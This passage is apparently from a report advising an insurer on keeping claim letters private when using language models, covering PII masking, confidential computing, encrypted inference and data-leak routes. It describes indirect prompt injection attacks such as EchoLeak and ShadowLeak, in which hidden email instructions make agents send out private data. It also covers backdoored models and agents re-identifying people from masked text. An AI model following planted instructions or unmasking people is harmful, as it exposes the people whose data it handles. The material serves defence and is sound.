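Filtering text takes little computing time. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) report that Privacy Filter typically took 0.17 seconds per text on one graphics processor. Their own detector, built at Cisco, took 0.02 seconds, but it looks only for structured details such as card numbers, not names.

### How much do the detectors miss?

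The main measure is recall, the share of identifying details that a tool finds. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter independently on 32 datasets, and the results were well below OpenAI's best figures:

| Tested by | Text | Recall of Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Synthetic texts in six languages | 98.0% of tokens |
| OpenAI | The German texts among them | 96.5% |
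| OpenAI | Synthetic legal questions and medical consultations | 79.5% of tokens |
| Uppala | English customer-support messages | 84.1% of complete details |
| Uppala | Synthetic medical texts | 81.8% of complete details |
| Uppala | English financial documents | 49.0% of complete details |

Part of the gap comes from how results are scored. Uppala gave no credit for a partly masked name, and datasets differ in what they label as personal. Hsu and Berlin relabelled one dataset and found that the same detector's recall for driving-licence numbers was 91% with their labels and 31% with the original ones. The original labels also marked a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although nothing in the sentence suggests a passport.

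OpenAI's filter also finds more personal data when the text introduces it. In a synthetic test, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, and 32% when the number stood alone. For addresses, the figures were 41% and 21%. The address at the top of Ms Weber's letters has no such phrase before it, so the filter may well miss it.

The insurer can improve on these figures by training the filter on its own letters. OpenAI trained it on a tenth of the training examples from the legal and medical dataset, which raised recall on that dataset from 79.5% to 96.0%. Uppala trained a different model on 100 labelled German support messages. The model beat the filter without extra training on such messages, though under a more lenient matching rule.

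Even high recall leaves many letters exposed. Suppose a tool finds 97% of details, each letter contains five, and the errors are independent. The chance that it finds all five is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so about 14% of letters keep at least one. If the prompt includes all four of Ms Weber's letters, with 20 details in total, the chance that the tool misses at least one rises to 46%. To keep the share of letters with a missed detail below 1%, the tool would need a recall of about 99.8%.

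*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured this effect on 1,000 synthetic British documents with about 26 details each. The best existing tool, GLiNER Guard, left at least one complete value visible in 58% of them. Privacy Filter did so in 81%, or 33% if one ignores the names of organisations, which it doesn't look for. Counting values that GLiNER Guard masked only in part raises its figure to 83.5%. The simple calculation, which assumes independent errors at GLiNER Guard's measured recall, gives about 88%, which is slightly too high because misses cluster. A detector that fails on an unusual surname may fail on it in every letter, so some customers get much less protection than average.

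Beskorovainyi's own tool combines two existing detectors with extra rules, and once it finds a name, it masks every occurrence. It left a complete value visible in only 0.2% of the test documents. But those documents came from the same generator that Beskorovainyi had used to develop the tool, and none were real.

Restoration was nearly perfect in English, with one failed placeholder in 760 answers. In Russian, the software restored about 5% of name placeholders incorrectly, mostly because it chose the wrong grammatical form of a surname. German surnames change less, but an insurer should still check forms such as "Webers". The models also invented placeholders, for example for an organisation that the document did not name. No software can restore those, so the handler would see the placeholder itself.

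Some tools replace a name with a realistic substitute, such as "Ms Schneider", instead of a code. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial with 100 queries in which a language model tried to guess the original values. Its success rate was 1.53% for codes and zero for substitutes. Substitutes also make it harder to spot a name the tool missed, since a reader cannot tell which names are real. But if the tool fails to restore the original name, the claim file will contain a plausible name belonging to nobody in the case, which a handler is less likely to notice than `PERSON_1`.

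### What the remaining text gives away

Even if the detector misses nothing, the model still receives an account of a burst pipe, a plumber's visit and a boy with asthma. Under the law, that text is personal data for the vendor if the vendor can reasonably identify Ms Weber, and recent experiments suggest that such identification has become much easier.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. They gave language models a web-search tool and asked them to name each person. They tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had succeeded. After standard software had masked the names of people, places and organisations, the most successful model still identified 85.3% of the subjects. The masking changed only 0.42% of the characters and left in details such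 as a job, a project and a time span, which were often enough to identify someone.

Without web search, three open-weight models could name between 15% and 28% of all 822 people from what they had learned in training. An attacker can also tell which guesses to trust, because the six strongest models with web search were right 89% to 97% of the time when they expressed high confidence.

These figures overstate the risk to Ms Weber, who may have no public profile that mentions her pipe. They better reflect the risk when the insurer sends letters from a surgeon, a local politician or the owner of an unusual business. The attack also requires somebody with access to the prompt who wants to identify its subject. Masking still protects against a curious employee or a thief who searches stolen files for names.

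Stronger editing hides identities better but makes the text less accurate. Wen and Li replaced identifying facts with false ones, which cut the models' average success at identifying people from 75% to 34%. An insurer can hardly do that to a claim it wants summarized, because the summary would repeat the false facts. In a more useful experiment, a small model learned to mark the phrases that past attackers had relied on. Removing those phrases reduced average success to 35% while changing 2.6% of the text. Telling the models not to identify anyone reduced the number of names in their answers, but they had often already found the person by searching. The instruction also wouldn't stop a person who reads the stored prompt from working out who it describes.

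Leaving the sentence about the son's asthma out of the prompt is better than disguising whose son he is, since the handler's question can be answered without it.

### What the model loses

Replacing names with placeholders can also make a model's answers worse. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave five models from 2024 the same tasks with and without placeholders and restored the originals before scoring. The average loss across 11 benchmarks was up to 6.9 percentage points.

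The loss was far greater on the benchmark that tests answers drawn from retrieved documents, which is the one most like the claims tool. GPT-4o mini's score there fell from 0.80 to 0.32, but its score on a test of reasoning through long stories did not change. The score on those stories did depend on the method, at 0.70 with consistent placeholders and 0.52 with a uniform "redacted" marker, which left the model unable to tell the characters apart. Telling the model about the anonymisation made no clear difference.

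Much of the damage came from masking things that identify nobody. In one question the software replaced "Earth" and "Sun", and the model could no longer answer what causes a solar eclipse. In another it hid two exchange rates, and the model answered that the euro had fallen when it had risen. Privacy Filter also tends to mask too much. In Uppala's customer-support test, more than half of what it marked did not match the dataset's labels. The insurer should leave amounts of money and dates of damage in the text where it can, and test the tool on old claims with known correct answers. The best way to mask also depends on the question. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that replacing details with substitutes worked better than deleting them when users wanted structure or empathy rather than precise facts.

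Masking names at the gateway hides them from the model vendor and the cloud service that runs the model, but not from the data platform, which already stores the letters.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing gives the model the full text but is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading it. Normally, a server's administrator can inspect the memory of any program running on it. A processor with this feature sets aside an isolated virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The administrator can still switch the virtual machine off, but would see only encrypted data. Language models also need similar protection on the graphics processor, which does most of the computation. NVIDIA's recent chips block outside access to their memory and encrypt the traffic between themselves and the main processor.

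The insurer also has to know that its prompt is going to such a machine and not to an ordinary server. Remote attestation provides the evidence:

1. The insurer's software sends the machine a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software that started on the machine.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
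4. The insurer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the insurer trusts.
5. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only that isolated machine can open it.

The fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't prove it harmless. If the approved version logs prompts, attestation will still succeed, so somebody has to read the code, and read it again after each update. If the code is published or audited, attestation could give the insurer the evidence that zero data retention lacks, because it covers the software running at the moment of the request and not just on the day of an audit. A vendor could run its misuse checks inside the same machine.

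The slowdown from confidential computing can now be small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 processor, which shrank as the inputs grew. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with the default installation of standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so the 1% to 3% is what an expert can achieve.

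Getting a frontier model this way is harder. Google Cloud rents out confidential machines with H100 GPUs and Intel's isolation technology (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026), and Microsoft's Azure has a similar product. A customer can load an open-weight model onto such a machine, but not Claude or GPT, because their developers don't release the weights of their leading models. The vendor has to build the isolated service for those models. Since 2025, Google has offered Gemini on confidential hardware in customers' own data centres, and Cohere, a Canadian vendor, sells encrypted inference in its Model Vault. Anthropic published a design for confidential inference in 2025, but the design alone doesn't give customers a setting they can turn on. The insurer should ask whether attestation covers the exact model and service it uses, and which data leaves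 the isolated machine.

The hardware has weaknesses too. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to infer secrets from timing or patterns of memory access, and manufacturers issue fixes. Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025 academic teams showed that a person with access to a server could attach inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory and, in some cases, extract the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary server pass for a protected one. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of the protection. But the cloud provider has physical access to the servers, and it is one of the parties the insurer wanted to exclude. Confidential computing therefore protects much better against a dishonest administrator or a hacked server than against a cloud provider determined to cheat.

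### Computing on encrypted text

With homomorphic encryption, the server computes on encrypted numbers and only the customer can decrypt the result, so the customer doesn't have to trust the server with readable text. In a toy version for addition, the insurer wants a server to add 7 and 5 without learning either number. The insurer adds a secret 100 to the first and a secret 200 to the second, and sends 107 and 205. The server returns their sum, 312, and the insurer subtracts 300 to get 12.

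Real schemes use much stronger mathematics and can multiply as well as add. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a language model. The customer's computer turns the prompt into numbers and encrypts them. The server holds the model's weights unencrypted and combines them with the encrypted numbers. Because the scheme can only add and multiply, the server must approximate other functions, such as the exponential, with polynomials. Each multiplication also reduces how much more computation the encrypted number can support, so the server must regularly refresh it, which is slow.

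Their system took 366 seconds on one H100 to process a prompt of 128 tokens, which is fewer than 100 English words. The model was the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds in November for a prompt of the same length on the same model and type of processor, and 25.3 seconds on eight processors. These times cover reading the prompt, not writing an answer. *Cachemir* (2026) addresses the writing stage by letting the server reuse encrypted results from earlier tokens.

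The prompt for the handler's question can easily reach 2,000 tokens. Even if processing time grew only in proportion to prompt length, eight H100s would need more than six minutes to process it with a model far weaker than Claude. The method is improving quickly but is not yet usable for this work.

Even if the method ran at full speed, customers would still have to place some trust in the vendor. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the procedure, so their method doesn't prove that it ran the right model. The server also learns the prompt's length. A vendor could not read the results of its own misuse checks, since only the customer has the key. Anthropic insists on monitoring its strongest models, which gives it a reason besides speed not to sell them this way. An older alternative splits the prompt between several computers so that none sees all of it, but that requires heavy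 communication and, in some versions, operators who do not secretly cooperate.

### Running an open-weight model

If the insurer runs the model on its own hardware, no vendor or cloud provider receives the prompt. Models it can run this way are already good at some demanding tasks. In Wen and Li's experiment, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash were among the five most accurate configurations, level with the best closed models tested. The experiment covered only one task and did not include Claude or OpenAI's largest models. The insurer would learn more by running a few hundred old claims through both open-weight and closed models and asking handlers to grade the summaries without knowing which model wrote them.

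The hardware a company needs depends largely on how much memory the model takes up. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 70 gigabytes if each weight takes one byte, plus room for the prompts, so it barely fits on one 80-gigabyte processor. A model with a trillion weights doesn't fit on eight. The cost per question depends on how busy the server is. If a suitable server costs €20 an hour, or about €175,000 a year, each question costs 48 cents at 1,000 questions a day and about half a cent at 100,000, provided the server can keep up. A small insurer may therefore pay more per question for privacy than a large one, not counting the cost of staff to run the server.

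The insurer also takes over the security work. It has to patch the software, restrict access, keep the logs and replace the model when a better one appears. No vendor will watch for stolen accounts. A badly protected server run by the insurer could be a greater risk to Ms Weber than a well-run cloud service that keeps a copy of the data for 30 days.

Kimi and GLM come from Chinese companies, and some buyers object to that, although downloaded weights cannot send letters anywhere by themselves. The real concerns are narrower:

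- Some model files can run program code when a computer loads them. The insurer should use a format that holds only numbers and read any code supplied with it.
- A developer could train a model to behave differently when it sees a particular phrase. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere showed in 2024 that such behaviour can survive later safety training, and testing may not reveal it. This applies to models from any country.
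- An agent with internet access could send data out, through a hidden behaviour or an ordinary mistake. Blocking outgoing connections prevents both.
- A model may give slanted answers on political subjects. That matters little for burst pipes, but more for a chatbot that talks to the public.

The insurer could also combine the measures by using its own model only for files in which its software can detect health details, and masking the rest before sending them to Claude.

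### What each measure hides

| Measure | What it hides | From whom | What the insurer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction or pseudonymisation | Most names and numbers, but not the story | Model vendor and the cloud service running the model | The detector, and that nobody identifies people from the rest |
| Confidential computing | The whole prompt and output during processing | The operator's administrators and other software on the machine | The chip makers, the approved software and the data centre's physical security |
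| Homomorphic encryption | The content of the prompt and output, but not the prompt's length | Everyone who runs the server | The encryption, its own handling of the key, and that the server runs the right model |
| Open-weight model on its own hardware | The whole prompt and output | Model vendor and cloud provider | Its own staff and security, and the model's behaviour |

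## How does data leak when the contracts are in order?

Ms Weber's letters can reach the wrong reader even if the insurer has signed every contract, keeps inference in Europe and uses a model without retention. A colleague may have permission to open them, a software fault may switch off a protection, an outsider may trick the assistant into sending them away, or a handler may paste them into a private chat account. Retention and residency terms do little to prevent this, because the data leaks while somebody is using it.

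### Old sharing mistakes

An assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot searches everything its user has permission to open, which in most companies is more than anyone intended. People share folders with the whole company to save time and never restrict them again. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls this oversharing the largest data security risk of deploying Copilot. Its example is a site with sensitive personnel files that is open to all employees. The mistake may go unnoticed while people have to browse to the site, but Copilot brings up the files as soon as someone asks a related question.

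According to the website Shadow AI Watch, Business Insider reported in November 2024 that several Microsoft customers had found that Copilot gave employees access to executives' inboxes and personnel documents. The cause was incorrect permissions, not a defect in Copilot.

It is harder to say how common the problem is. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* reports that Copilot accessed almost three million confidential records per organisation in the first half of 2025. The figure comes from Concentric AI, which sells data-security software and took the data from its own customers. It also doesn't show how many of those records the user should not have been able to see, since Copilot also reads confidential files when a handler asks about her own claims.

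Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* advises companies to hide the obviously sensitive sites from Copilot first and then look for less obvious mistakes. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery setting hides a site from Copilot but leaves its permissions unchanged, so an employee who has the address can still open the files.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

A company can label an email "Confidential" and set a policy that keeps emails with that label away from Copilot. In early 2026 these policies stopped working for Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails from both. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" was responsible and dates the first customer reports to 21 January.

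Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February. The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft found the error and began deploying a fix within three hours. But on 19 February the fix had still not reached every affected customer, so for some the fault lasted at least four weeks. It may have lasted longer, because Microsoft did not clarify whether 21 January was the date of the first reports or of the update that broke the policy.

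Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because Copilot returned only emails the user had written. That makes the fault much less serious than a leak to strangers. But the insurer would have set the policy to keep such text away from the model altogether, and a summary pasted into a shared document could reach people who never received the email. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether information had crossed boundaries inside customers' organisations.

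The first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", and few people noticed it until BleepingComputer, a security news site, covered the fault two weeks later. An insurer shouldn't rely on such alerts. It can put a labelled email about an invented project in each folder and ask Copilot about the project, as Office365ITPros did after the fix. It can then repeat the test regularly.

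By design, the policy also did not initially protect labeled files in every location. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that from mid-April the block would apply to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever customers stored them.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell the two apart. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into an email, document or web page that the model will later read on someone else's behalf. Insurers are particularly exposed because they have to read letters from strangers.

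The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could follow those instructions and send internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) lists emails, spreadsheets and chats among the data at risk.

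Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft completed the repair on its own servers that month and that customers had to do nothing. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

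Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that the underlying flaw is that agents process trusted and untrusted data together. Fixing one product doesn't remove that flaw, and a year later Copilot had another vulnerability of this kind, SearchLeak. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) lists emails and authentication codes among the data at risk. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak critical and states that the company had already fixed it and nobody had exploited it. Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak required some action by the user.

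### How well do the defences work?

Vendors now train their models to ignore planted instructions and test them with simulated attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), from the security firm Gray Swan, describes a public competition, and the *INFUSE* benchmark (2026) includes older and smaller models. The table draws on TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) for OpenAI's own tests, and on The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* for Anthropic's.

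| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's competition, 272,000 attempts by 464 people | 13 leading models | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| OpenAI's tests, August 2026 (TechRepublic) | Three versions of GPT-5.6 | 2.9% to 3.8% |
| OpenAI's tests, October 2026 (Cross) | GPT-6 Sol | 2.9% |
| Anthropic's browser test (The Decoder) | Claude Opus 5 | None in 129 scenarios |
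| Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts (The Decoder) | Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 | 5.5%, 2.8% and 2.0% |
| *INFUSE*, no added defences | Mixed, average | 15.4% or 19.6%, depending on the judging method |

The rows can't be compared with each other, because the attacks differ and some tests count single attempts while others allow several. If the insurer chose Opus 4.8 to avoid the 30-day copy that comes with Fable, it would get a model that was easier to trick in Gray Swan's benchmark. Opus 5 would suit the insurer better, because it was tricked least often of the three and Anthropic does not list it as a Covered Model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt injection tests.

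An attacker with a low success rate can still succeed by trying many times. If each letter had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, a fraudster who sent 200 different letters would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Standard tests can also miss attacks that a specialist would try. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's programming tool in which no attack succeeded. It reports that a researcher's targeted attempts then worked 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on models from every provider it tested, though PromptArmor sells monitoring for such risks.

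Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools aimed at AI agents. The insurer should therefore choose a model that resists prompt injection, but design the claims tool on the assumption that some attacks will get through.

### Connected agents

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can act on what it reads. RK (2026) argues in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* that the weak point is usually the workflow around the model. Agents query live data, call outside services and change records, sometimes before anyone has read the output.

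Each outside service is also a new recipient of data. Suppose the insurer lets its agent use an online translation service for letters in Polish. The agent may send the service a whole letter, including medical details, even though none of the insurer's contracts cover that service. The region setting on the insurer's data platform controls where the model runs, but not where the translation service runs.

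ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, allowed an outsider to exploit such connections. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, a crafted email could make it collect sensitive data from the inbox and send it out. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, with no known victims. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, where the agent ran, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the user's company might have recorded nothing in its own monitoring. An insurer that uses a vendor's agents therefore needs the vendor's record of each action as well as its own logs.

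### Tools nobody approved

In 2023 Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices after employees uploaded confidential source code to ChatGPT. If a claims handler pastes Ms Weber's letter into a personal account, the insurer's agreements don't apply. Consumer terms often allow training on conversations unless the user objects, and the insurer can't search the account or delete the conversation.

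Surveys suggest that sensitive data exposure through AI tools is common, but vendors often run these surveys. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too*, reports that 47% of security leaders in a BlackFog survey had experienced such exposure, in some cases through approved tools. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data leaks, also found that companies can't see much of what their staff share with AI tools, so the respondents may not know the full extent of the exposure.

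Blocking chat sites on office computers helps, but an employee can still photograph a letter with her phone and upload it to a chatbot. She has less reason to do so if the approved tool is as good as the one she uses at home.

### Controls that match the routes

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together make these attacks possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft. The claims tool must read strangers' letters, so the insurer has to limit the other two conditions or keep the letters apart from the systems that hold other data.

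- Least privilege. The tool should open only the file for the claim in question. If a fraudster's letter contains hidden instructions, the model can then reveal little beyond the fraudster's own file. The same limit stops a curious handler from searching the whole archive.
- Separation. One model can read the letter without access to tools or other files, and return only fixed values, such as a date. A second model acts on those values and never sees the letter. Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking text from outside so that the model treats it as material to work on, but a model may ignore the marking.
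- Approval before sending. A person should confirm any message or payment that leaves the company, after seeing the recipient and the full content. Handlers who have to approve 200 harmless actions a day will stop reading them, so the insurer should reserve approval for actions that matter.
- Limits on destinations. The network can block every address that is not on a short list. This works even when the model has obeyed the attacker, unless a service on the list can pass the data on.

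### When does the insurer have to report a leak?

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must report a personal data breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must keep an internal record of every breach. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, a proposal to extend the deadline to 96 hours is still awaiting a committee decision in the European Parliament.

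A breach can happen without a hacker, for example when a handler uses Copilot to read a colleague's medical claim without authorisation. Pasting Ms Weber's letter into a personal chat account is very probably a breach too, and the mention of her son's asthma makes the risk harder to dismiss. A flaw like EchoLeak is not in itself a breach if nobody exploited it, but the insurer should ask how the vendor knows that nobody did. The Copilot label fault is less clear, because the insurer would have to find out whether any summary reached someone who should not have had it.

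A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, and the European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat the controller as aware once it has been told. If AWS discovers a leak and Snowflake takes a week to tell the insurer, the insurer's 72 hours to report it normally start when Snowflake's message arrives. The insurer could miss the deadline if that message goes to an administrator who mistakes it for a routine service alert. The insurer can report in stages, so it shouldn't wait until it knows everything.

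### Leaks from the vendors' own stores

Data has also leaked from AI vendors and their suppliers. In March 2023 a fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database with more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an attacker had taken API customers' names and email addresses, but no prompts, from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. The ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI handed over in the New York Times case were consumer logs.

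Most of these disclosures involved consumers' chats or account details, not prompts businesses had sent under no-training contracts. That is weak evidence that business logs are safe, because a vendor that loses them has to tell its customers but not necessarily the public.

Among the other routes, the sharing mistakes and the label fault affected real customers, while EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and SearchLeak were flaws that researchers reported, with no known victims. Zero data retention at the model vendor would not have prevented any of these problems, because the data came from live mailboxes and documents. It would limit the damage from a break-in at a vendor, which could expose many companies' prompts at once.
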